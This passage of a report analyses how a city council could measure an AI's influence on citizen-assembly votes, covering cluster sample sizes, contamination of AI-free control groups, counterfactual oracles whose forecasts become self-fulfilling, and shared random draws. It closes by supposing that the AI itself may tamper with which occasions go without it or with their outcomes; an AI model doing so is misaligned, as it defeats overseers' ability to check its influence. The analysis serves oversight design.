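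Without clustering, detecting a 10-point shift in support takes 392 people in each arm, using the largest possible value, 0.25, for each *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying by 3.45 to account for clustering and dividing by the 50 people in each assembly gives 28 assemblies per arm, after rounding up. A 5-point shift takes four times as many people, or 109 assemblies per arm. The 8-point difference in the council's example would require 43 assemblies per arm, for a total of 86 assemblies and 4,300 residents.

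Mata, Meyer and Page (2026), in *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions*, found a similar penalty when planning a trial of an AI chatbot that sends study messages to chemistry students. Randomizing individual students would let them detect an effect as small as 0.13 standard deviations. Randomizing whole laboratory groups of about 25, with an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.10, raised the smallest detectable effect to 0.25. The design effect is 3.4, and its square root, 1.84, accounts for nearly all of that increase. Mata and colleagues preferred to randomize individuals, even though some students would share messages with classmates in the control group. The council can't randomize individual members of an assembly, because they talk to each other for days.

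Adding members to each assembly soon stops helping. However large the assemblies become, the number needed per arm to detect a 10-point shift can't fall below 392 × ρ, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. Smaller assemblies require fewer residents in total. With 12 members each, the design effect falls to 1.55, and the council needs 51 assemblies per arm but only 612 people, compared with 1,400 people in 28 assemblies of 50. But each arm then needs 23 more venues, facilitators and sets of experts, and a dozen people may deliberate differently from 50.

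### How alike members of a group become

These totals depend heavily on ρ, which the council can't know in advance. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, distinguish two causes of clustering. The first is that members of existing groups, such as neighbours, often resemble each other before they meet. Assigning people to assemblies by lot removes this resemblance, apart from chance similarities. The second is the discussion itself, and assignment by lot can't remove the clustering it causes.

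Fu and colleagues proved that when group members influence one another, researchers can't analyse the results as if nobody had interacted, even if they assigned individuals to groups at random, though some experimenters have argued otherwise. In their simulations with randomly formed groups of four, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true effect only 82% to 84% of the time. When assemblies are the same size, the safe method is to calculate each assembly's percentage and treat it as one observation.

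Published measurements of ρ range from almost 0 to nearly 1, depending largely on what the groups had to do. The lowest come from groups whose members discussed a subject and then answered a questionnaire. *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) reports on the American Institutes for Research's trial of 76 groups, in which most intraclass correlations were below 0.02. The researchers called this negligible and didn't adjust for it. In groups of 12, the usual size in the trial, a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of only 1.22. But in a 50-member assembly the same correlation gives 1.98, which nearly doubles the number of residents the council must recruit.

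The largest collection of such groups also shows little pressure towards agreement. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 372 small groups from 21deliberative polls, where members answer privately and don't have to reach a decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinion within a group fell by an average of only 0.013. They expect much more convergence in groups that must reach consensus or vote by show of hands. This is only indirect evidence about ρ, because a whole assembly can move 10 points in one direction without its members becoming more alike, and ρ rises if other assemblies move the other way.

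In *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus*, a 2014 study of discussion groups of nurses, students and homemakers, discussion made members of a group more alike and the groups more different from one another. The average variance within groups fell from 12.49 to 8.79, while the standard deviation between groups rose from 5.40 to 7.63.

Groups that must agree produce much higher intraclass correlations. Fu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 94 groups of five had to choose a principle for redistributing income and set a poverty line. Among women in mixed groups, the intraclass correlation was between 0.18 and 0.27 for how often they raised topics such as caring for children, and between 0.31 and 0.39 for how long they spoke. These figures measure behaviour rather than votes, and people respond to topics that someone else has raised, so they may overstate how closely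 private votes would cluster.

Juries are close to the upper limit of ρ. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, 13 mock juries of 12 people considered the same rape trial. Nine unanimously acquitted, two unanimously convicted and two couldn't agree. If each juror counts as voting with their jury, ρ is about 0.8 or higher, however the two hung juries split. The 156 jurors therefore provide little more information than 13 people deciding independently would.

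| Intraclass correlation | Similar values | Design effect with 50 members | Assemblies per arm, 10-point shift | Assemblies per arm, 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Most attitudes in the trial by Carman and colleagues | 1.98 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.05 | Planning assumption | 3.45 | 28 | 109 |
| 0.18 | Lowest value in the reanalysis by Fu and colleagues | 9.82 | 77 | 308 |
| 0.39 | Highest value in the same reanalysis | 20.11 | 158 | 631 |
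| 0.80 | Mock juries that had to agree | 40.20 | 316 | 1,261 |

Besides protecting members from pressure, having 50 people vote by secret ballot rather than agree on a verdict could reduce the number of assemblies the council needs by hundreds. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 seems a reasonable assumption for assemblies that vote in secret and needn't reach consensus, but the council should recalculate after the first round, separately for each arm. A small pilot would give too imprecise an estimate. With 20 assemblies of 50 and a true value of 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.02, which is consistent with design effects from about 1.5 to 5.4.

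Even the lower totals are large by the standards of real deliberations. Fifty-six assemblies of 50 would need 2,800 members. If residents were as willing to attend as those the Swiss organisers invited, the council would have to send about 110,000 letters. An event the size of America in One Room, with 40 or so groups of 13, could detect only shifts of at least about 15 or 16 points if half its groups worked without AI and ρ were 0.05. Carman and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with all four kinds of deliberation combined, and 0.5 for each kind separately. For a vote near 50%, these are shifts of 10 and 25 points.

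Online groups are cheaper. Li and colleagues paid people $20 an hour for sessions that averaged half an hour. If ρ were 0.2 in their groups of three, the roughly 130 groups in each condition would be enough to detect a shift of about 12 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote. But a short text chat among three strangers is weak evidence about what residents would decide after several weekends of study.

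### Ways to manage with fewer assemblies

The council could take its reference occasions from smaller decisions. If the city awards 600 small grants a year and withholds the AI from 20% of them, it collects 120 reference decisions a year and can tell a 50% approval rate from a 60% one in about two years. The stakes are low, so going without the AI does little harm. But people feel less strongly about a grant to a chess club than about a new tax, and the AI may influence the two kinds of decision differently.

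Several cities that use the same AI could also combine their records. With a withholding probability of 5%, twenty cities that each hold twelve votes a year would collect 12 reference votes a year, which shortens the wait from 343 years to 17. The cities would have to agree on what counts as working without the AI, and votes within one city would probably resemble each other, which creates another design effect.

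The council could reduce the number of withheld occasions it needs by pairing similar assemblies and drawing lots within each pair to decide which goes without the AI. If the results of paired assemblies have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the comparison by about 1 − *r*. This can help greatly when the units are districts, because one commuter suburb will probably resemble another. It helps much less when the council forms assemblies by lot from the whole city, because they already start out alike and most of their differences arise during discussions, after the pairing.

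Pairing also raises the minimum number of assemblies needed to show an effect at the usual 5% standard. If the AI has no effect, chance alone decides which results fall in which arm. With three assemblies in each arm, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide them, so a perfect separation in either direction has a probability of 2/20, or 10%, which misses the standard. Four per arm give 2/70, or about 3%, so the minimum without pairing is eight assemblies. Five pairs give 2/32, or about 6%, so with pairing the council needs at least six pairs, or twelve assemblies.

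Having so few groups also limits the statistical methods the council can use. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* reports a pilot with seven mock juries. The researchers couldn't reliably fit a model of vote changes that accounted for clustering, and they treated their test of those changes as a description of the pilot.

#### Adjusting for earlier opinions

The council can use the views residents gave before their assemblies met to correct for chance differences, such as the AI-free assemblies starting with more supporters. If these earlier views have a correlation of *r* with the final votes, the adjustment removes a share *r*² of the variation between individuals. That is about half for a correlation of 0.7, but only 16% for a correlation of 0.4.

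Deliberation weakens this correlation. *Beyond Polarization* compared participants in two international deliberative polls with control groups that only answered the surveys. On 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, participants' opinions kept less of their original ranking than the control groups' opinions did. A participant who started out keener on a proposal than another was more likely to end up less keen than they would have been in a control group. The more a deliberation makes people reconsider, the less their earlier opinions help to predict its result.

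Adjusting for members' personal characteristics would only slightly reduce the number of large assemblies needed. With 50 members and ρ = 0.05, about 72% of the variance in an assembly's result comes from differences between assemblies, and only 28% from differences between individual members. Mata and colleagues assumed that personal characteristics would explain 20% of the variation between students. Removing the same share of the variation between members would reduce the number of assemblies needed per arm only from 28 to 26. The reduction would be larger if an assembly's average starting opinion predicted the result of its discussion.

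Fu and colleagues achieved a larger improvement in a simulation, where adjustment reduced the typical error from 0.65 to 0.45, roughly equivalent to doubling the sample. But the groups had only four members, and the researchers had made the outcomes depend on the characteristics they adjusted for. Adjustment is still worth doing, since the council needs the opening survey anyway, but it should choose the method before it sees the votes. Otherwise someone could try several adjustments and keep the one with the most convenient result.

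#### Pooling across issues

The council could hold a few assemblies on each issue and combine the results across issues. Suppose it convenes four AI-free and four assisted assemblies on the road charge and finds an AI effect of 8 points. With ρ = 0.05, the standard error is about 9 points, so the council can learn very little from this result alone. But suppose it also knows from many other issues that the AI's effect averages 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points across issues.

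A *partial-pooling* estimate is a weighted average of the road charge's own result and the average for all issues. The weight on the road charge's own result is

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *v*),

where τ is the standard deviation between issues and *v* is the squared standard error. Here *w* is 16 / (16 + 86), or 0.16. The estimated effect becomes 3 + 0.16 × (8 − 3), which is 3.8 points, and its standard error falls to 3.7.

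Pooling gives the smaller error only if the AI's effect on the road charge is typical of its effects on other issues. If the AI was neutral about libraries and bus lanes but strongly slanted on road charging, pooling would pull the road-charging estimate towards the small average effect and understate the slant. The council also has to estimate τ from the data, and twenty issues with standard errors of 9 points would hardly show whether the AI's effect varied by 4 points between them or didn't vary at all. Pooling is therefore best for routine supervision. For a contested tax, the council should use enough members and parallel meetings to get a reliable estimate without pooling.

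### Predicting the vote instead of observing it

A more ambitious remedy is to have a model predict what people would decide without the AI, using other information about them. Christiano argues that a sophisticated predictor could need very few direct observations of the people it predicts. Someone who hears an overseer ask workers to be careful with some boxes can expect the overseer to object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen a box dropped. Similarly, a model could use surveys, council debates, traffic records and votes in other cities to predict what people would decide about the road charge.

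A counterfactual oracle needs some help of this kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network had only 26 numbers to memorise, yet they tracked its progress in steps of 500 erased rounds. At 0.6 reference votes a year, one step would take more than 800 years. Asking several questions under one erasure event provides more training data, but less than the number of questions suggests. Suppose the oracle forecasts the result in each of 40 wards and the draw erases all the forecasts together. If the correlation ρ between the wards' results is 0.5, the design effect is 20.5, and the 40 results are worth about two independent ones.

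A good predictor plausibly needs few observations, since models already learn a great deal about people from text and surveys. But fewer observations leave fewer chances to find out that the predictor is wrong. If it correctly predicts the outcome of all six reference proposals, its true error rate could still be as high as 39%. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the council would need 59 correct predictions in a row, which would take 98 years.

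Predicted percentages are easier to check than predictions of whether a proposal will pass. If the predictor typically misses by 5 points, six reference votes are enough to estimate its average slant to within about 5 points either way. The council can then subtract that slant from later predictions. Using the predictor this way makes each reference vote more informative, because the council has to average out only the predictor's misses, not all the differences between proposals.

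The check covers only the kinds of proposal that came up without the AI, so it can't establish that the predictor is right about the first road charge in the city's history. The related data may also reflect the AI influence that the council wants to remove. If residents wrote their survey answers after months of reading AI-written material, a model that learns from those answers could confidently predict an influenced opinion, and six reference votes on other subjects would probably not expose the error.

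### Why old reference votes lose their value

If a council waits decades for enough reference votes, its residents' opinions will also change in the meantime. Some residents move away, fuel prices change, and people get used to charges they once resented. An old reference vote only shows what residents wanted without the AI at that time.

Suppose average support without the AI drifts by 3 points a year, up or down at random. After ten years, the typical drift is 3 × √10, or 9.5 points, which is larger than the 8-point effect the council wants to measure. It should therefore give recent votes more weight, but then it has fewer useful votes. Even with the best possible weighting, the squared error doesn't shrink towards zero. It settles at about

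δ × *s* / √*r*,

where δ is the drift per year, *s* is the standard deviation of the yes vote from proposal to proposal, and *r* is the number of reference votes per year. With δ = 3, *s* = 12 and *r* = 0.6, the squared error is about 46, which gives a standard error of 6.8 points. Collecting votes for another century wouldn't improve it. Six reference votes a year would reduce it to 3.8 points, and halving it would take sixteen times as many votes a year.

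The council could update its record by surveying former members of its AI-free assemblies, which would cost much less than convening new ones, but their new answers would no longer be free of the AI's influence. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes a similar survey of the America in One Room participants and their control group about a year after the event. In the council's case, former members will have spent that year among neighbours, newspapers and officials who use the AI. Drawing new members can at least keep the AI out of the next deliberation. The council therefore has to keep withholding the AI on some occasions for as long as it uses it on others, instead of running one large experiment and treating the result as permanent.

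Parallel assemblies avoid most of this problem for a single decision, because they all meet within the same few weeks. Their result is out of date only if the council uses it later, for instance to decide whether to raise the charge after five years.

### What a wide interval allows an AI to conclude

Suppose 28 AI-free assemblies of 50 give the road charge 54% support. With ρ = 0.05, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 59%. An AI that follows what residents want without AI influence could reasonably conclude that the charge would not have reached the 60% that the city's rules might require, but not that a majority supported it. With only six AI-free assemblies, the interval would run from 40% to 68%, and the AI couldn't draw either conclusion.

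An equal result in both arms can also be mistaken for proof that the AI has no influence. If 28 assisted and 28 AI-free assemblies produced the same average support, the interval for the AI's effect would still extend about 7 points in each direction, so the council couldn't rule out a shift of 5 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points in each direction would take about 54 assemblies per arm. Leakage makes this mistake more likely because AI influence on the AI-free assemblies brings the two averages closer together.

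A wide interval also doesn't justify using the assisted result by default. An AI that combines evidence with its earlier beliefs will rely more on those beliefs when the evidence is weak. Suppose one AI initially expects 62% support without its help and another expects 50%, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. After six AI-free assemblies average 54%, their estimates are 59% and 51%. If 28 assemblies produce the same average, the estimates are 56% and 53%. With six assemblies, the designers' choice of starting belief influences the AI's conclusion more than the residents' votes do.

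## How AI influence reaches the control groups

These sample sizes assume that the AI has no influence on the AI-free assemblies. In practice, some of its influence will reach them. This *leakage* pulls their votes towards those of the assisted assemblies, so the AI's effect looks smaller than it is.

Suppose a share *c* of the AI's effect leaks. With *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ now standing for average support without and with the AI,

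AI-free vote = *Y*₀ + *c* × (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀), and

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀).

If *c* is 0.3, support for the road charge in the AI-free assemblies is 54 + 0.3 × 8 = 56.4% instead of 54%, and the measured effect falls from 8 points to 5.6. The number of assemblies needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*)², which is about 2.

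| Share of the effect that leaks | AI-free vote | Measured effect | Sample needed | Assemblies per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 8 points | × 1 | 43 |
| 0.125 | 55% | 7 points | × 1.3 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 56.4% | 5.6 points | × 2 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 4 points | × 4 | 170 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 2 points | × 16 | 677 |

In the last row, even the AI-free assemblies reach the 60% that the city's rules might require.

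The second row is a benchmark from medicine. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers 234 articles on mental health trials, where typically about one in eight people in the control group received the treatment anyway. A chatbot is much easier to get than a course of therapy, so the council should expect a higher rate unless it takes precautions.

Doubling the sample helps the council detect the smaller effect and measure the AI-free vote more precisely, but it doesn't bring that vote back from 56.4% to 54%. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about medical trials and adds that contamination usually differs between the arms, in which case it can exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it.

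If the council knew *c*, it could undo the error:

*Y*₀ = (AI-free vote − *c* × assisted vote) / (1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.3, this gives (56.4 − 18.6) / 0.7, or 54%. But a council that guessed 0.1 would get 55.8%, and one that guessed 0.5 would get 50.8%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of *c*, which in turn depends on how the influence reaches the control groups.

### Members who use AI themselves

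AI influence reaches a control group most simply when a member asks a chatbot about road charging. Most of the evidence on how often people do this comes from paid online studies, whose organisers want human answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways large language models (LLMs) distort such studies. In *partial mediation*, participants use a model for part of the task, such as translating a question or wording an answer. In *full delegation*, an AI agent completes the whole study for them. In *spillover*, people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, even if it isn't.

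Estimates of the first two vary widely. In a pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though people also do this for reasons other than using AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 250 people answering a survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses from the recruitment platform Prolific and in over 80% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

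The best evidence is more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The 1% figure doesn't count help from other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

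However, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once. This figure is more relevant to an assembly, because its members have weeks to look something up, rather than the minutes a survey takes. If each member of a 50-person assembly had only a 5% chance of consulting a chatbot, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one did so and could pass on the chatbot's arguments when the members talked to each other.

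Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. None of the 50 people whom Xu and Malkin asked to abstain appeared to use it, but with so few people the true rate could still be about 6%. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. Asking them directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image they couldn't copy together reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Crowd workers mostly want to finish quickly, but a conscientious assembly member might turn to a chatbot to understand the charge better. The council should therefore explain why it wants members to abstain and give them another way to get their questions answered.

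### Conversation between the groups

Members of the control groups can also pick up the AI's arguments from people in assisted assemblies. Mata, Meyer and Page, whose chatbot sent study messages to chemistry students, looked for both routes. They call it *crossover* when people in the control group gain access to the treatment, and *spillover* when people who received the treatment influence the control group.

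Mata and colleagues randomized individual students in one lecture course and whole laboratory sections in another. Any control student who asked for the chatbot would have received it, but none asked in either course. None asked the next semester either, when the researchers randomized individuals in three more lecture sections. Yet the treated students liked the messages, and most control students who answered a survey had contact with classmates outside class.

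The survey, which 109 students answered, suggested an explanation. Seventeen treated students (about 30%) had shared the messages or their contents with classmates. Only five control students (10%) knew the chatbot existed, and one reported that a classmate had shared anything from it. Some control students had probably received information without knowing where it came from. If treated students shared equally with both groups, about 15% of the control group would have been exposed.

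The absence of crossover should not reassure the council much, because its residents already know about chatbots and have them on their phones. The spillover is more relevant. It shows that the council would miss much of the spillover if it asked only the AI-free members, so it should also ask the assisted members what they passed on and to whom.

Mata and colleagues then worked out how much spillover they could tolerate. If 30% of the control group received the full treatment, the smallest effect they could detect with individual randomization would rise from 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations, still below the 0.25 for randomizing laboratory sections. Individual randomization therefore remained the more sensitive design until contamination passed 1 − 0.13/0.25, or 48%. To recover the original sensitivity at 30% contamination, they would need 3,265 students instead of 1,600. (Their printed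 formula omits the square in 1/(1 − *c*)², but their figure includes it.)

The same reasoning would mislead the council. With 50 members per assembly and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, randomizing individuals would be more sensitive than randomizing assemblies until leakage reached 1 − 1/√3.45, or about 46%. But with that much leakage, the AI-free vote would be 57.7% instead of 54%. Mata and colleagues want to know whether the messages help students at all, so they can accept a diluted effect as long as they can detect it. The council intends to use the AI-free percentage itself, so it needs that percentage to be accurate.

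Randomizing whole assemblies doesn't stop members of different assemblies from meeting outside them. If 2,150 people sit in assisted assemblies in a city of 400,000, an AI-free member with 150 local acquaintances would know 0.8 assisted members on average and have about a 55% chance of knowing at least one. In a town of 40,000, the average would be eight. Friends and colleagues know each other, so real contacts would be concentrated among fewer members than these estimates assume.

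### Expecting AI, or refusing to work without it

An AI can affect an assembly without supplying any arguments. Members who expect AI-written speeches may distrust a neighbour who speaks unusually well. Rilla and colleagues call this *anticipatory* spillover and warn that reminders not to use AI can make it worse by suggesting that other people are using it.

People also react to being in the group without AI. Some may feel unfairly treated and make less effort, while others may work harder to show that they can manage without it. In a drug trial, a placebo prevents such reactions by hiding who received the drug. Researchers interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said that hiding who has AI is often impossible, because participants know whether they are talking to one. These reactions can move the AI-free vote in either direction, so the formula for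 *c* can't correct for them.

Some people refuse to take part in trials that restrict their use of AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran trials in which it paid programmers to work on tasks they chose, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the second trial, which began in August 2025, more programmers declined to take part than in the first because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the 57 who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

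AI was probably most useful for the missing programmers and tasks, so METR concluded that the trial probably understated how much AI speeds up programmers. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

Refusals could distort the road-charge vote in the opposite direction to leakage. Suppose a fifth of residents rely heavily on AI, and that without it 64% of them would support the charge, compared with 51.5% of everyone else, making overall support 54%. If the heavy users all leave the AI-free assemblies but stay in the assisted ones, the AI-free vote falls to 51.5% and the AI's effect appears to be 10.5 points. Leakage could then raise the AI-free vote back to about 54%, and the council would have the right figure only because the two errors happened to cancel.

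Under the assembly protocol, members learn which condition they are in only after they arrive, which limits such losses but doesn't stop people from walking out. METR is considering shorter trials, higher pay and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. The council can apply the last idea by using a published rule to select which issues enter the draw, because officials might hold back the issues on which they most wanted the AI's help.

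### Influence that reaches both groups

News coverage, expert opinion and past decisions can carry AI influence to every assembly in the city. An expert who prepares a talk without AI may still have learned about road charging from AI-written reports. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since the release of ChatGPT, and that brief use of a language model can leave people with less varied ideas when they later work without it.

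This influence is harder to notice than leakage from one group to the other, because it can leave the difference between them unchanged. If AI-written news raises support by 3 points everywhere, the AI-free assemblies might vote 57% in favour instead of 54%, and the assisted ones 65% instead of 62%. The difference is 8 points either way, which correctly measures what the briefings add, but no comparison between the two groups can reveal that 3 of the 57 points came from AI.

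Past decisions also shift later AI-free votes, and the shift can build up. If each year's AI-assisted decisions move opinion by 2 points in the same direction, and residents keep half of any previous shift, the total is 2 points after one year, 3 after two and 3.5 after three. The total approaches 2 / (1 − 0.5), or 4 points, and the AI-free vote approaches 58% in favour.

### When another oracle is still answering

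AI influence can also leak in through counterfactual oracles if a city has more than one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the events that erase the two oracles' answers. If the first oracle predicts that its operators will turn to the second, its best answer is E[*F* | *E*₁], the expected vote when its own forecast is missing but people may have read the other one. The council wants E[*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂], the expected vote when both are missing.

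The problem arises even if nobody asks for a replacement. Suppose the council and a local newspaper each run an oracle, and each independently withholds its forecast at random from 1% of votes. When the council's forecast is withheld, the newspaper still publishes its own 99% of the time. The council's oracle is therefore rewarded almost entirely on votes that a forecast has influenced. Both forecasts are withheld in only one vote in 10,000, or about once every 833 years at twelve votes a year.

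In the earlier example of voters who like to join the winning side, the vote was 54% with no forecast and 0.54 + 0.6 × (*p* − 0.5) after a published forecast *p*. If both oracles give the answer *x*, each one's best answer satisfies

*x* = 0.54 + 0.99 × 0.6 × (*x* − 0.5),

so *x* is about 59.9%. That is almost exactly the self-fulfilling forecast of 60% that the design was supposed to avoid. Neither oracle gains anything by influencing voters. Each correctly predicts a vote that the other has influenced, and as they learn from such votes their forecasts climb together. Larger withholding probabilities reduce the error only slowly. At 5% the answer is still 59.3%, and even at 50% it is 55.7%.

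A *shared draw* fixes this by using a single random event to erase both forecasts. *E*₁ and *E*₂ then always happen together, so each oracle's best answer is again 54%. The city also loses less, because at least one forecast is missing from 1% of votes instead of nearly 2%.

AI tools in assemblies need a shared draw for the same reason. If the council drew separately for the AI that writes briefings, the AI that sorts questions and the AI that moderates discussion, each with a 50% chance of being off, only one assembly in eight would use none of the three. Separate draws help identify which tool has the most influence, but a single draw produces far more AI-free assemblies.

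The shared draw covers only the operators who join it. The council can bind its own contractors and perhaps persuade the newspaper to join, but campaigns, betting firms and chatbot companies will probably go on forecasting. The 54% then refers to a vote without the scheme's forecasts but with forecasts from outside it.

### Keeping the groups apart

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence each other. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a small trial that did this, in which 233 participants received different kinds of messages about saving resources. The researchers assigned friends who enrolled together as a unit, recruited at most one person per dormitory room, and didn't tell participants that other groups existed. The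 council can copy the first two precautions by placing friends in the same kind of assembly and inviting only one person per household. It can't hide that there are two kinds of assembly, because it has to publish the rules of a public decision.

Supervised venues keep AI out of the meetings. Several researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops and blocked websites, which would let members look up traffic figures without a chatbot. But members could still use AI at home. Holding the deliberation over a single residential weekend would prevent most of this, but it would exclude people who can't be away from home and give the rest less time to think. The interviewees described a similar trade-off, in which short, tightly controlled trials isolate an AI's effect but resemble ordinary use less.

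Holding AI-free assemblies in different districts or towns from the assisted ones reduces chance conversations between the two groups. AI influence can still reach the AI-free assemblies through national news and online discussion, and the council has fewer and more varied units to compare.

A *washout period* is a gap that lets an earlier influence fade before people decide without the AI. It suits a standing panel that sometimes uses the AI and sometimes doesn't. But the gap might have to be long. If the effect of the council's briefings faded as slowly as that of the GPT-4o conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 3 of the 8 points would remain after a month. Waiting also doesn't undo decisions that the city has already carried out, because residents keep paying a charge even after they forget the briefing that recommended it.

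#### Measuring exposure

Since some leakage will occur, the council needs to estimate *c*. One suggestion in Paskov and colleagues' interviews is an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. The interviewees would let researchers exclude those participants, but the council shouldn't do so in its main analysis. People who consult chatbots may differ from other residents, so removing them from only the AI-free assemblies could make the two groups different. The council should instead count every vote and use the admissions to estimate *c*.

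Workers underreport their AI use even when their answers are anonymous. Sehgal and colleagues asked some Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. Others received lists of statements and reported only how many were true, which hid their individual answers and produced an estimate of 14%. But about 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT every week, and 68% of the weekly users whose histories the researchers examined had used it for a study. If the two samples are comparable, at least 43% of workers had used ChatGPT for a study. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 people whose speed or pasted text revealed AI use admitted it.

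A tracer could help detect influence that people don't recognise. The assisted briefings might illustrate the charge with a memorable but unimportant example, such as a night nurse who drives to work at five in the morning. After the vote, the council would ask AI-free members whether they had heard of the nurse. It would also ask about a decoy example that appeared nowhere, to allow for false memories. If 30% said they had heard of the nurse and hardly anyone claimed to know the decoy, about 30% had some contact with the briefings' contents.

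However, *c* is a share of the effect, not of the members. A member who hears half the argument over lunch might shift half as far as someone who read the briefing, while a single well-informed member might shift a whole assembly. Mata and colleagues treated every exposed student as fully treated, which is a cautious assumption for people who only overhear something, but less cautious when those people then spend several weekends persuading others.

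### Varying the share of assisted assemblies

The council can also measure leakage by deliberately varying it. In a *randomized saturation design*, it draws lots to decide what share of each district's assemblies will use the AI, and draws again to decide which ones. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) gives an example with five groups of five people. In two groups, 60% of the members receive a treatment, in two others 20% do, and in the fifth nobody does. Comparing the untreated people in the 60% groups with those in the 20% groups shows how much other people's treatment affects them.

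Support for the road charge in AI-free assemblies might be 56.4% in districts where 60% of assemblies use the AI, 54.8% where 20% do, and 54% where none do. The council would then see the leakage directly and could use 54% as its answer.

The design assumes that influence doesn't cross district boundaries and that only the number of assisted assemblies in a district matters, not which ones they are. Liu and colleagues stress that random assignment doesn't make these assumptions true. If residents of a district with no assisted assemblies work beside people from a district with many, the 54% will be too high.

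Few cities have enough districts for a reliable test, either. Liu and colleagues' basic test depends on how many ways the districts' labels can be arranged, as the minimum number of assemblies did earlier. With two districts at 60% and two at 20%, there are only six arrangements, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance 1 time in 6 (17%). The test can also check whether leakage exceeded a limit, such as raising support by more than 1 point in any assembly, but with so few districts, failing to find a violation is only weak evidence that leakage stayed within the limit.

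Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that the more precisely such a design measures spillover, the worse it is at detecting the treatment's average effect.

#### Extrapolating to zero exposure

If no district will go entirely without the AI, the council can draw a line through the results at 60% and 20% and extend it to zero. The estimate is 1.5 × 54.8 − 0.5 × 56.4, which is again 54%. But if the two results are equally precise, the estimate has 2.5 times the variance of either one. It also assumes that leakage rises in a straight line. If a few assisted assemblies were enough to spread the AI's best arguments through a district, support could be 51% at zero and still be 54.8% and 56.4% at the two levels the council observed, and the council couldn't detect the error from its data.

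Related methods increase the treated share in steps and fit a curve to the results. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) shows that this can work without any information about who influences whom, provided that the outcome follows a simple enough curve. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) gives the price of extending the curve beyond the observed range. If β is the degree of the curve (1 for a straight line, 2 for a parabola) and *p* is the largest share treated, the extrapolation multiplies the variance by

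(β / *p*)^(2β).

Both papers estimate what would happen if everyone received a treatment. The council can use this result if it counts withdrawing the AI as the treatment, with *p* as the largest share of assemblies that lose the AI. If half of them lose it, the factor is 4 for a straight line and 256 for a parabola, and if only a tenth do, the factors are 100 and 160,000. To get a reliable estimate of the city without the AI, the council therefore has to remove the AI from a large part of the city.

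Even a perfect extrapolation would describe a city without the council's AI, not a society that never had AI. Supervised venues, separate districts and washout periods can't show what that society would want either, because they mainly limit the AI influence that reaches people after the draw. Opinion polls from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 describe a public that had never used such chatbots, but fuel prices and bus services were also different then, and no random draw separates the effects of those changes from the influence of AI.

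## Protecting the draw and the choice of occasions from tampering

Leakage is mostly accidental, but the council's 54% could also be wrong because someone interfered with the choice of occasions that went without the AI, or with their outcomes. The AI itself may have a reason to interfere, depending on how its designers reward it.

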